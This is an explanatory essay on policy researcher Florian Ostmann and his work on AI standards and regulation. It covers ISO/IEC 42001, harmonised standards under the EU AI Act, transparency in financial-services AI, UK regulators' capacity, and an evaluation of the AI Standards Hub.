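# Florian Ostmann on AI standards and regulation

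## Ostmann's career and how technical standards are made

Florian Ostmann is a policy researcher who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and on the technical standards that companies and regulators use alongside the law. Until early 2026 he worked at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. There he led the institute's part in the AI Standards Hub, a partnership with the national standards body BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. He is now at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE).

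Ostmann's views matter partly because regulators and international bodies have asked for them, though he is neither a regulator nor a legislator. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK, commissioned one of his main projects, and he advises the OECD and the World Economic Forum. His views also matter because standards have become part of how AI law works. In the European Union, a company can now show that it meets one of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, by following a standard that a committee of experts wrote.

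### Career

Ostmann has an MA and a doctorate from University College London and a Master in Public Policy from the Harvard Kennedy School. His doctorate was in political philosophy, according to the FCA's author page *Dr Florian Ostmann*. His early jobs had little to do with standards. LSE's profile *Dr Florian Ostmann* lists the Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy at Harvard, the Pan American Health Organization, and consulting on autonomous vehicle policy, social impact measurement and responsible investment. One of his later projects also concerned investment, assessing how data and machine learning could help investors spot the risk of modern slavery.

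At the Turing he led the policy theme within the public policy programme. SCAI's *Florian Ostmann* (2023), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI in December 2023, listed him as Head of AI Governance and Regulatory Innovation. He later became Director in the same field. Much of his sector-specific work was on financial services, and the work of these years included a report on AI in finance and another on regulators' capacity to oversee AI.

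Ostmann also holds advisory posts. He belongs to the OECD's Network of Experts on AI and to a World Economic Forum working group on "resilient governance and regulation". The OECD's profile *Florian Ostmann* lists him in the network's expert group on AI incidents. He has contributed to an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes standards.

LSE (2026) announced his move to its Data Science Institute on 25 March 2026. He joined as Distinguished Policy Fellow, together with Chris Thomas, a Turing colleague who had led a project on whether regulators were ready for AI. They are to help run an annual forum on AI and the social sciences, produce its accompanying report, and expand the institute's work on AI governance, with an emphasis on training policymakers.

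### What a standard is and how a committee writes one

A technical standard is a document of agreed requirements or good practice. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A standards body is a recognised organisation whose expert committees write these documents. The best-known international body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which works on information technology jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Europe has CEN and CENELEC, and the UK has the British Standards Institution (BSI).

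ISO/IEC 42001 is a good example because it covers AI and its history is easy to follow. It is a management system standard, so its requirements apply to an organisation rather than to a particular piece of software. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and decide how to treat them, assess the impact of its AI systems, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the privacy professionals' association, adds practical details such as an inventory of data, tools, computing power and staff skills, and event logs for the AI systems. The standard leaves open how to do most of this. The introduction to the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), states that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes",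 so a hospital and a bank can both follow it with quite different procedures.

ISO makes a standard in six stages. First, someone proposes a project, and the national bodies on the relevant committee vote on whether to take it up. A working group of experts then writes successive drafts until its members agree. These experts formally act as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. The draft next goes to the parent committee, where the national bodies represent their countries, and the committee revises it in response to their comments. In the fourth stage, every national member of ISO, whether or not it sits on the committee, has three months to comment and vote. The fifth stage is a final yes-or-no vote lasting about two months, after which ISO publishes the standard.

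At each of the last two votes, a draft passes only if at least two thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. For example, if 30 participating members vote and other countries bring the total to 48, the draft needs at least 20 yes votes from the 30 and fails if 13 or more of the 48 vote no.

Committees aim for more agreement than the vote requires, though. Hallensleben (2025), in *Generative AI and international standardization*, wrote as chair of the European committee on AI standards that work on a draft continues until "most stakeholders" can agree. There is no fixed threshold, but in practice this means something close to unanimity, so one stubborn objection can delay a committee for months before it votes. Hallensleben also qualified the idea that experts are independent. Large companies can pay people to do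 standards work full time, and these people know the procedures well enough to advance their employers' agenda more easily than an academic who struggles to fund travel.

National bodies nominate experts to the working groups, collect comments at home and cast their country's vote. Hallensleben reported that more than 50 countries have "mirror committees" for this purpose. BSI's committee for AI is called ART/1. When ISO/IEC 42001 was in draft, anyone in the UK with a free account on BSI's website could read it and comment until Monday 2 January 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub's page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. A second post there offered latecomers a form and a couple of extra days.

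The same page dates the pre-draft stage to 26 August 2020, the draft to 9 November 2022 and publication to 18 December 2023. The publisher's catalogue, IEC (2023), gives the same publication date. The final vote ran for eight weeks, from 6 October to 1 December 2023, which fits ISO's account of the procedure. The standard took just under 40 months, a long time in AI, and more than 26 of those months passed before the draft stage. Hallensleben pointed out that the international committee settled most of its programme between 2018 and 2021, before the boom in generative AI.

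### Voluntary standards, regulations and harmonised standards

A regulation is a law that binds everyone within its scope, and its authority comes from the democratic institutions that passed it. A standard has no such authority and relies on the respect it earns through the breadth of its committee and the agreement reached there. EU law connects the two through harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request. Following one creates a legal presumption of compliance with the matching law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the finished text against the law and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, an authority that doubts a company's compliance has to disprove it.

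| | Who writes it | Must a company follow it? | Legal effect of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Expert committee of a standards body | No, unless a law or contract requires it | None automatically |
| Regulation | Legislators | Yes | The company meets its legal duty |
| Harmonised standard | European standards body, at the Commission's request | No | Presumption of compliance, once the Official Journal cites it |

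The AI Act counts many uses of AI in employment as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 17 requires a company that provides a high-risk system to have a quality management system, which is a documented way of controlling how it designs, builds and maintains its product. This duty is broad, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about how much paperwork satisfies it. A standard, EN 18286, gives more detailed requirements for governance, documentation and control over the AI system's whole life. If the company follows EN 18286, the law presumes that it has met the part of the Act that the standard covers. The company may instead design its own quality management system, but then it has to show that this meets the Act's requirements.

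CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and at the end of that month CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it gained the presumption of conformity only on 14 October, after the Commission had published its decision in the Official Journal. The duties for systems like the hiring software were due to start on 2 August, which would have left providers without a recognised standard for ten weeks. Legislators postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

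ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard, but that does not automatically make it a harmonised one. CEN approved it without changes on 13 March 2026, according to iTeh Standards' copy of *Information technology*, and CEN's national members had until September to adopt it. The UK's member is among them, although the UK has left the EU. The Commission holds that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system in the AI Act, so it asked for a separate document. The mismatch is probably one of purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 exists to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", while the high-risk rules exist to protect other people's health, safety and rights. A company that has put ISO/IEC 42001 in place may have done much of the work Article 17 requires, but it cannot rely on the presumption of conformity.

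### AI assurance

AI assurance covers testing, auditing, certification and other ways of checking and showing that an AI system meets stated expectations. If an auditor calls a company's risk controls "adequate", a customer learns very little without knowing the criteria the auditor used. A standard can supply them. It also makes results comparable, since two auditors who work from the same clauses should reach similar findings.

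ISO/IEC 42001 supports both internal and external assurance. It requires an organisation to run internal audits and have its managers review the results. Outside firms, including Bureau Veritas, DNV and BSI, offer certification against the same requirements. BSI therefore both helps write standards and sells certification against them. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* says part of the aim is to "reassure stakeholders" that a company is developing its systems responsibly.

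How much a certificate should reassure customers depends on the standard behind it. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that an organisation has a working process for managing AI, not that any particular model works well. A certified firm could still release a hiring tool that ranks applicants badly, but it should have assessed that risk beforehand, be monitoring the tool and have a procedure for fixing it. A customer would need other tests, and probably other standards, for evidence about the tool itself.

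### Which views are Ostmann's own

Less is on record about Ostmann's own views than his career might suggest, because he has published so much of his work jointly. The reports on finance and on regulators' capacity have co-authors, as does a post on AI transparency for the FCA's website, which uses "we" throughout. It is fair to assume that he accepts the main argument of a report that carries his name, especially if he led the work, as IAPP's *Florian Ostmann* says he did for the finance report. Particular sentences cannot safely be attributed to him, since nobody outside the team knows who drafted them or who gave way in a disagreement. When work was commissioned, the client also helped choose the question.

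Talks and interviews are better evidence of his personal opinion. In a video interview that James (2024) listed as *AI Governance and Regulatory Innovation*, for example, he discusses trustworthy AI, the launch of the Hub and possible cooperation between Ireland and the UK. The words are his, but he was speaking as a senior member of the Turing, and people speak more loosely than they write.

Material from the AI Standards Hub needs the most care. Ostmann led the Turing's work on the Hub, but it has three partners, including a standards body with a stake in the subject, and many of its pages are unsigned, so they don't necessarily reflect his views. For instance, the Hub's guide *Standards at a glance* says that standards bodies usually review their standards at least every five years and that AI will probably need faster revision. Ostmann may well agree, but without a statement of his own,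 this remains the Hub's view. His advisory roles call for the same caution. The OECD notes on his profile that authors' opinions are not necessarily its own, and a seat on one of its expert groups does not commit him to what it recommends.

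## Two reports on what regulators need to oversee AI

Ostmann's most detailed work on regulation is in two reports he wrote with colleagues at the Turing. The first, written for the FCA, covers the information that people inside and outside a financial firm need about its AI systems. The second is about whether regulators have the skills, staff and organisation to oversee AI. Regulators need both the information and the skills, since a bank's test results are of little use to an official who cannot interpret them.

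### AI in finance and where its risks come from

*AI in Financial Services* (Ostmann and Dorobantu, 2021) splits AI into three elements. Machine learning builds a system from data instead of hand-written rules. Non-traditional data is any kind of data firms have not historically used for a task, such as bank transactions for judging a loan applicant or car sensor readings for pricing insurance. Automation reduces or removes the human role in a task.

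A product may contain only one or two of these. Banks have long used fixed rules to flag suspicious payments automatically, and a loan officer can make every decision with the help of a machine learning model that predicts defaults. A lender that uses machine learning to score people on their transaction history and rejects them automatically combines all three. If it starts turning away good customers, the fault could lie in the model, the data or the lack of human review, and each would need a different remedy.

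Ostmann and Dorobantu traced many AI risks to four sources of difficulty. Data quality is harder to check when datasets grow and firms reuse them for new purposes. Models can also be difficult, because some are so complex that even an expert cannot work out from the formula how inputs lead to outputs. Some pick up patterns that defy common sense, such as a higher income being linked to a higher risk of default under certain conditions. Others keep adapting after launch, so their performance may slip unexpectedly.

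The remaining difficulties are supply chains and scale. A bank that buys its model may not be able to find out what data the vendor used or see code that the contract treats as a trade secret. One system handles far more cases than a clerk does, and if many firms buy it, its mistakes spread across the market. Both problems have grown since 2021. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that third parties supplied a third of firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named.

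### Transparency and the refused loan

The report takes five principles from existing guidance for the public sector: fairness, sustainability, safety, accountability and transparency. Transparency here means that the relevant people have access to the relevant information about a system. Ostmann and Dorobantu called it a "logical first step" because the other principles depend on it. For example, a lender cannot correct an unfair model without knowing which inputs drive its decisions. They saw accountability as enabling the other principles too, since a firm that answers to nobody has little reason to produce the information. Transparency is not enough on its own, because a lender could publish a discriminatory formula in full and keep using it.

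A firm needs the information both to ensure that its system is trustworthy and to demonstrate this to others. Ostmann included both purposes when he presented the work alone in *AI in Financial Services*, a set of slides with the same title as the report, so it is safe to count this among his own views.

System transparency is access to information about the logic by which a system turns inputs into outputs. It covers which inputs the system uses, how it transforms them, and what would have to be true for it to give a particular result. The report has a deliberately simple example:

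credit score = 200 + 0.5 × weekly income in pounds

Anyone who can read the formula can see all three things. Income is the only input, each extra pound adds half a point, and a score of 600 requires a weekly income of £800. More complex models may need explainability methods, many of which involve changing the inputs and measuring how the output changes. These can show reliably what would have changed a decision, but often give only an approximate account of how the model works. Ostmann and Dorobantu therefore advised caution with models that nobody can read directly. They pointed out that simpler models are often just as accurate, and thought a simpler model could be worth using even if it was somewhat less accurate.

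Process transparency is access to information about how people designed, developed and deployed an AI system. The report divides a system's life into nine phases, from the business case to retirement, and distinguishes four levels of information about each. For the testing phase, these would be the results, the procedure the team followed, who was responsible, and whether the work met a recognised standard.

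Either kind of transparency can be internal, for people in the firm, or external, for customers, regulators and others. To extend the report's formula, suppose a lender requires a score of 600. Its system records an applicant's weekly income as £750, gives her a score of 575 and refuses the loan.

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| System transparency | The risk team can see that income is the only input and how much each pound counts. | The lender tells the applicant that her income decided the result and that £800 a week would have been enough. |
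| Process transparency | A customer service agent can see that the system used £750 and took the figure from her bank transactions. | The applicant learns which figure the lender used and how to dispute it. The FCA can see how the lender tested the system and who approved it. |

Suppose she really earns £820, because a second job pays into an account the lender never saw. Her score should have been 610. The explanation of the formula was accurate, but she could find the mistake only by learning which figure the lender had used. The agent also needs access to that figure and the authority to correct it.

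Ostmann and Dorobantu also gave four reasons for withholding information. Too much detail can confuse customers and make them distrustful. Fraudsters could use knowledge of a detection system to evade it. Disclosure can reveal the commercial secrets of firms and their suppliers. It can also expose personal data, sometimes indirectly, when an attacker infers from a model what was in its training data. In Ostmann and Dorobantu's view, none of these reasons justifies general secrecy, because each applies only to particular information and recipients. For example, a bank might hide its fraud model from customers and still show it to the FCA.

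That is convincing for systems a bank builds itself, but when it buys a system, the vendor may decide what the bank gets to see. Ostmann and Dorobantu answered that a firm might have to turn down such a system, which is harder to do when a few suppliers dominate the market.

### What the report left out

The report takes no position for or against adopting AI. It surveys possible benefits and harms, some of them hypothetical, without estimating how likely they are. Ostmann and Dorobantu also did not judge whether existing regulation was adequate.

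They covered only narrow AI, meaning systems limited to the predefined tasks for which people developed them. They saw "limited prospect" of general AI, with abilities as broad as those of the human mind, in the foreseeable future. Later developments have undermined this judgement. Foundation models, which firms can adapt to many tasks, are not narrow in the report's sense, whether or not they match every human ability. By 2024, they made up 17% of AI uses in the Bank of England's survey. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model led the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury to contact the largest financial firms urgently about cyber security, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*.

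The transparency framework is also harder to apply to general-purpose models. Nobody can describe a chatbot's logic by listing its input variables, as they could for a credit model, because a chatbot accepts anything a customer types. Information about how the chatbot was developed therefore matters more, but the firm using it often doesn't have that information. Ostmann raised this problem with the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October 2023. He pointed out that firms often reach large language models, the technology behind chatbots, only through a developer's online interface (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He suggested a shared framework for gathering information, so that regulators would not each have to "knock on companies' doors".

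### The Financial Conduct Authority since the report

Ostmann and Dorobantu left open whether AI in finance needs rules of its own. The FCA has held that it does not, and relies on general rules. The main ones are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for what happens in their area. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, defended this approach in July 2026, when the regulator published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance by one of its executive directors. By then the FCA also had an AI Lab, where firms could test their use of AI with the regulator.

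Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the financial regulators for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to the law firm HFW's *AI in financial services*, the committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance on how its rules apply to AI and on senior managers' accountability for harm. The regulators rejected the criticism in April 2026. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee’s claims on wait and see approach* (2026) reported the FCA's reply that its existing rules already covered AI.

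More practical guidance followed on 19 October, when the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026). It contains examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and the AI Lab. In late November the FCA addressed AI agents, which can act on a customer's behalf. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA was most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments, and firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation. Firms must also communicate transparently, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*.

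This last demand is for what the 2021 report calls external transparency. The report may have helped shape the FCA's thinking, but this is hard to establish because the Consumer Duty already requires firms to communicate clearly with customers.

### Whether regulators were ready

The FCA is among the better prepared of the UK's more than 95 regulators. At the Lords hearing, Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association, said that some regulators had not yet thought about what AI meant for their work. *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) had examined this gap for the Office for AI, a government unit. Ostmann was the third of its six authors.

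The researchers first had to compile a list of regulators, because no single list existed. The regulators range from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which oversees people who shoe horses, according to *Are regulators fit for AI*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The team held in-depth interviews at large, medium and small regulators and piloted a survey tool. A working group of regulators, convened by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gave feedback throughout. These methods were good for learning what regulators found difficult but weaker for testing how well they performed, since the evidence came largely from their own accounts and an organisation has some reason to report that it needs more support.

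Aitken and colleagues distinguished regulating AI from regulators' own use of AI, and argued that any plan should cover both. Building or buying AI tools helps regulators' staff judge other people's. Regulators have since made progress with such tools. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes AI agents that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is developing to go through online purchases as a shopper would and look for hidden charges. The CMA has opened investigations into eight businesses as a result of this work.

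The interviews revealed gaps in the regulatory system as a whole, in individual organisations and among the people who work in them. Regulators coordinated poorly and lacked a common vocabulary for AI. Organisational problems were the most prominent, particularly difficulty taking in new knowledge about AI and spreading it among staff. Interviewees largely blamed these problems on a lack of strong senior leadership. Individuals, including leaders, needed training.

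As a remedy, the researchers proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, distinct from the AI Standards Hub. The official summary, the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, lists eight functions for it. The hub would bring regulators together on shared problems, study how companies use AI, look for risks and gaps in regulation, and develop regulatory solutions. It would also build shared AI tools, train staff, help regulators share people and equipment, and give industry and civil society a point of contact. Joining would be voluntary, with strong incentives, and the government would have to help pay.

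The host would be a politically independent centre of excellence in AI. Interviewees opposed a single AI regulator for the whole economy and feared that a unit inside government would threaten their independence. Ostmann stressed to the Lords that the demand for independence came from the regulators themselves. But the Turing produced the report and fits its description of the ideal host very well, so the institute had an interest in the proposal, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

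### What came instead of the shared hub

There is no sign that anyone built the hub as proposed. Thomas and Krook wrote in *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean* that the research did inform the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, which cited it. But the government began setting up its central function for AI risk inside a department, the kind of arrangement the interviewees had advised against. In January 2026 ministers wrote to 19 regulators, including the FCA, asking each for its own plan to support safe AI innovation, according to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026).

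The initiative closest in name was the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which consists of the FCA, the CMA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom. The pilot gave free, informal advice to companies whose products fell under at least two of the four regulators, whereas the Turing's hub would have built up the regulators' own expertise.

DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports 30 applications in the pilot year, which began in April 2024. Nine applicants received full responses and 11 others got some help. Full responses took 93 to 169 days, against a target of eight weeks. The whole project cost £1,269,248, or about £63,000 for each applicant helped, which also covered setting up the service, marketing and eight published case studies. Some applicants said the advice gave them confidence, and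 one company made the UK a priority market after receiving it.

One cause of the delays was that each of the four regulators had its own procedure for approving advice. They also differed in how much risk they would accept. A hub for dozens of regulators, as the Turing proposes, could face worse delays if it tried to issue joint positions. Training and shared software need much less agreement, so the pilot's troubles are little reason to doubt that part of the plan. According to the DRCF, the pilot also improved working relationships, and the four regulators have since shared lessons and prompts from their own use of AI. Smaller regulators, which have the most to gain from this kind of help, are not in the group.

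The Turing continued its work on readiness under Chris Thomas. Early in 2024 he and Krook described an update of the 2022 research that would let regulators assess themselves. *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* does this at three levels of detail: a summary of the whole organisation, and reviews of each stage of regulation and of individual activities. It helps a regulator find its own weaknesses, so it doesn't show whether regulators as a group have improved since 2022. The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* still finds some regulators short of resources and technical expertise.

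### Expertise without powers or money

An obvious objection to the shared hub is that regulators need legal powers and money as well as expertise. A regulator might understand what is wrong with an AI system but have no authority to demand documents from its developer. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, found "significant gaps" in legal coverage and called for clearer rights and new institutions. The institute's Michael Birtwistle gave the Lords the example of recruitment and employment, which have no regulator in the UK. A hub of existing regulators would therefore have no member responsible for software that ranks job applicants.

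Ostmann accepted much of this when he appeared beside Birtwistle. He told the committee that funding was "key" and that regulators' powers vary widely. Some cannot make rules, some can demand little information, and some must go to court to enforce anything. The FCA's authority usually covers firms that use AI, but often not the companies that develop it. He also said that regulators found it very difficult to share information with each other, and thought legislation could fix this fairly easily. Without that change, members of a hub could share training and tools but might not be able to share the results of their investigations.

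The sums have been small. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI capabilities, as Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (2024) reported. Divided evenly among 95 regulators, that would be about £105,000 each. Birtwistle's comparison was with the bodies that oversee aviation or medicines, which he said receive tens of millions of pounds a year. More money has followed, including an AI Capability Fund from the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government body that supports regulators.

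The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, is perhaps the clearest example of an organisation that has expertise but lacks powers. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called the AI Security Institute's technical ability world-class but said it still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation and had no proper link to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release.

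The objection shows that a shared hub would not be enough, but it is less convincing as a reason not to have one. The Farriers Registration Council will probably never employ an AI team, and pooled expertise may be the only kind available to a body that small. The FCA has more expertise but still lacks reach over major AI and cloud suppliers. The Treasury can bring these suppliers under direct oversight by designating them as critical to the financial system, but in April 2026 it was still gathering evidence on which ones to choose.

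## Standards as a tool of regulation, and who writes them

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper that left oversight of AI to existing regulators such as the FCA. It gave them five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. These principles are very general, so a regulator that wants lenders to be fair still has to decide what a fair lending model looks like and how a bank should test for it. Ostmann thinks technical standards can supply much of the missing detail.

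He set out this view in October 2023 at a workshop of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. He organised the workshop with three colleagues and chaired it. Digital Watch's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023) includes a transcript. He was there to present the AI Standards Hub, so he often spoke for its partners as well as for himself.

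### Detail for general principles

Ostmann told the workshop that standards help regulators apply the principles by "providing the detail that is needed to make those principles meaningful" in a given field. For example, a standard on fairness in lending could list the groups of applicants a bank should compare, the error rates it should calculate and the records it should keep. The FCA could then check whether the bank had done these things without first settling what fairness means. A hospital would need different tests under the same principle.

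He also made the more ambitious claim that standards could "fill regulatory gaps where regulation doesn't exist". The UK has no regulator for recruitment, for example, but a committee could still write a standard for testing software that ranks job applicants, and employers could ask vendors to follow it.

In both passages Ostmann was partly explaining the government's reasoning. He evidently shares it, since he introduced this part of the talk as following on from "why we think those standards are important".

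### Standards without legal force

A standard changes little if the companies that most need it can ignore it. The white paper's principles had no basis in law either, and the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in its 2023 report on UK regulation that regulators should have a legal duty to take account of them. If neither the principles nor the standards are binding, a vendor can skip testing that it finds expensive.

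Matilda Rhode of BSI gave the workshop several reasons why companies follow voluntary standards. Standards build trust with customers and along supply chains, help firms meet trade requirements, and in some sectors, such as medical devices, offer a path towards regulation. Most of these incentives depend on buyers caring whether a supplier follows the standard, so they protect the people who buy AI systems better than the people the systems judge. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic tool from a supplier that has no certificate, but a job applicant rejected by a ranking tool has no such leverage, because the employer is the customer.

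A stronger reply is that companies need both a legal duty and detail, because without detail they have to guess what the duty requires. The EU's AI Act combines the two, since its quality management duty is binding and EN 18286 describes one way to meet it. Standards' lack of legal force is therefore a serious problem for Ostmann's claim about filling gaps, where there is no duty for a standard to support. It is much less of a problem for his claim about detail, provided a regulator has the power to act on what it finds.

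The UK has mostly relied on voluntary standards. *Shaping tomorrow*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's strategy for 2026 to 2030, describes digital standards as "generally voluntary and set by industry and the tech community".

If standards had more legal force, it would matter more who writes them. Choosing a fairness test is only partly a technical matter. A lender could aim to approve the same share of applicants from each group, or to wrongly reject the same share of creditworthy people in each, and a model that does well on one measure may do badly on the other. If a committee picks one and the law then relies on it, the committee has made a political choice.

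### The groups missing from the committees

Ostmann supports standards, but he told the workshop that they can be "effective and fit for purpose" only if the people who develop them include every group with a stake in the result. Anyone may take part in principle, but he said that civil society has less of a voice than industry, and small companies have less than large ones.

Even so, he considered standards development very inclusive compared with how regulators make rules. This seems too generous. UK regulators usually consult the public on new rules, and they answer to Parliament. A standards committee isn't accountable in a similar way, so it depends more on having the right people take part.

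Nikita Bhangu, who headed digital standards policy at DSIT, told the workshop that most British technology companies are small or medium-sized and often have no standards expert to send to the committees. Her own department's technical team was very small too. Holly Hamblett of Consumers International, a federation of about 200 consumer groups, pointed out that many of its members handle complaints and test products themselves. Without them, the committees lose knowledge of how products fail in ordinary use, which a developer may not see. In her experience, policymakers tend to bring in consumer interests as an afterthought.

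Measuring how well a group is represented is harder than it sounds, because a committee could look balanced or unbalanced depending on who sorts its members into groups. The organisers' record of the session, IGF's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023), lists Ostmann under civil society, one of his Turing colleagues under the technical community, and Rhode, who works for the national standards body, under the private sector.

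### How the Hub tried to bring them in

The government promised the AI Standards Hub in its National AI Strategy of September 2021. The Hub opened in October 2022 with a six-month pilot, for which DSIT provided about £1.3 million. The Turing led the work, and all three partners also contributed resources. The Hub promises "special consideration" to groups traditionally under-represented on standards committees, naming civil society organisations and small firms as examples.

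Before the launch, the partners held roundtables and ran surveys with each group. Ostmann reported that all the groups expected standards to be important for governing AI but had given them much less thought than that importance would suggest. The partners asked what was holding people back and found four main barriers, on which he said they had based the Hub's four "pillars" of activity.

| Barrier | Closest pillar | What the Hub offers |
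|---|---|---|
| Information about standards is hard to find | Observatory | Databases of AI standards and AI policies |
| People lack the skills to contribute | Knowledge and training | Online courses and live training |
| Organisations are reluctant to spend staff time on standards | Community and collaboration | Workshops, online forums and a forum for regulators |
| Nobody is sure which standards matter most or which are missing | Research and analysis | Surveys of the field, studies of gaps and policy recommendations |

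The third pairing is the weakest. Ostmann described the barrier as employees having to convince their organisation that taking part is worth the time. A workshop may help them make the case, but it does not fund the weeks that committee work takes. A charity with five staff may be unable to spare anyone, however well it understands the subject.

Ostmann said the standards database had taken the most thought. When he spoke, it covered more than 300 standards, some published and some still in development. Users can search and filter the list, or follow a standard and get a notice when it reaches a new stage. They can also review a standard they have used, discuss it, or say that they helped write it. The notices may be the most useful feature for a small organisation, because public consultations on drafts are time-limited and easy to miss.

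### What the evaluation found

DSIT commissioned Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy, to review the pilot. In *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023) judged it "extremely successful". By the end of the pilot, the Hub's database held 346 standards, and people had opened 869 accounts on its website. Its forum for regulators had grown from 21 people to 71, drawn from 25 regulatory bodies.

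There is much less evidence that this activity made a difference. Most of it comes from 16 interviews and a survey, both conducted by DSIT, which also funded the Hub. The survey had 29 responses, equal to 3.34% of accounts. Taylor and colleagues warned that small changes in such a sample can change the percentages a lot, and that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply. But their summary gives three percentages and omits the small number of people behind each one.

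| What respondents agreed with | Reported share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| The Hub is helping the UK AI community influence and engage with standards | Nearly 70% | 17 of 25 |
| The Hub is a good place to collaborate and share knowledge | 82.4% | Probably 14 of 17 |
| The Hub is helping the UK gain an internationally recognised voice in standards development | 67% | 16 of 24 |

The 82.4% figure cannot be a share of all 29 respondents, since 24 of 29 is 82.8% and 23 of 29 is 79.3%. The only group of 29 or fewer that gives 82.4% is 17 people, 14 of whom agreed. If so, the other 12 respondents did not answer the question or are missing from the result for some other reason.

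The evaluation also gives two results for the same statement, 67% in one place and 56% of 25 people in another. The questionnaire contained two similar statements, about the UK's voice in market behaviour and in policy decisions, so the lower figure probably belongs to one of those.

The first and third results also depend on a generous cutoff. Respondents scored each statement from 1 to 10, and the evaluators counted any score of 6 or more as support, so a 6 counted the same as a 10. Bhangu cited the first result at the workshop, saying that 70% of respondents thought the Hub was helping to close the knowledge gap, but did not mention that this was 17 people.

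If all these respondents were right, the Hub made people better informed about standards and perhaps more willing to take part. To change a standard, some of them would still have to join a committee or comment on a draft, and the committee would have to accept what they proposed. For the change to be useful, the new text would have to be better than the old one, and companies would have to use it. The survey covers only opinions about the beginning of this process. Most interviewees said they could not judge whether the Hub had affected the adoption of standards, which is understandable after six months.

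Some of the activity data relates a little more directly to the committees' work. The Hub encouraged its users to comment on four draft standards, and its website sent 793 clicks to the BSI pages that held the drafts. The evaluation does not report how many comments followed or what became of them, though BSI runs the UK committee and could presumably find out. The partners said they would like to measure results such as a percentage increase in UK participation. They also listed the limited involvement of civil society among the pilot's problems, so the Hub had some trouble reaching one of the groups it was meant to help.

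A second evaluation could have answered some of these questions, but no results appear to have been published. It covers April 2023 to March 2025, according to Stotles' *AI Standards Hub Evaluation (Phase 2)*, a listing on a procurement website. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register, shows that the consultancy Europe Economics won the contract for £49,860 and was due to finish by 27 February 2026. DSIT invited the Hub's users to complete a survey for the evaluation about engagement, awareness, training and collaboration, so the findings may again consist largely of users' opinions.

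### Open committees in Europe

The sharpest dispute over who writes AI standards concerns JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Galvagna (2023) examined its role in *Inclusive AI governance*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute while the Act was still under negotiation. She wrote that EU policymakers appeared to be relying on standards for detailed guidance on protecting fundamental rights, but that standards bodies "seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy" for such decisions. A committee can gain expertise by recruiting human rights lawyers, but legitimacy is harder to fix because even a perfectly balanced committee would be unelected.

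In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates poor administration by EU institutions. According to the European Commission's summary of the complaint in its reply, the group considered AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It cited two court rulings to argue that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must therefore ensure they are developed openly. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and open up the committees' minutes and working documents.

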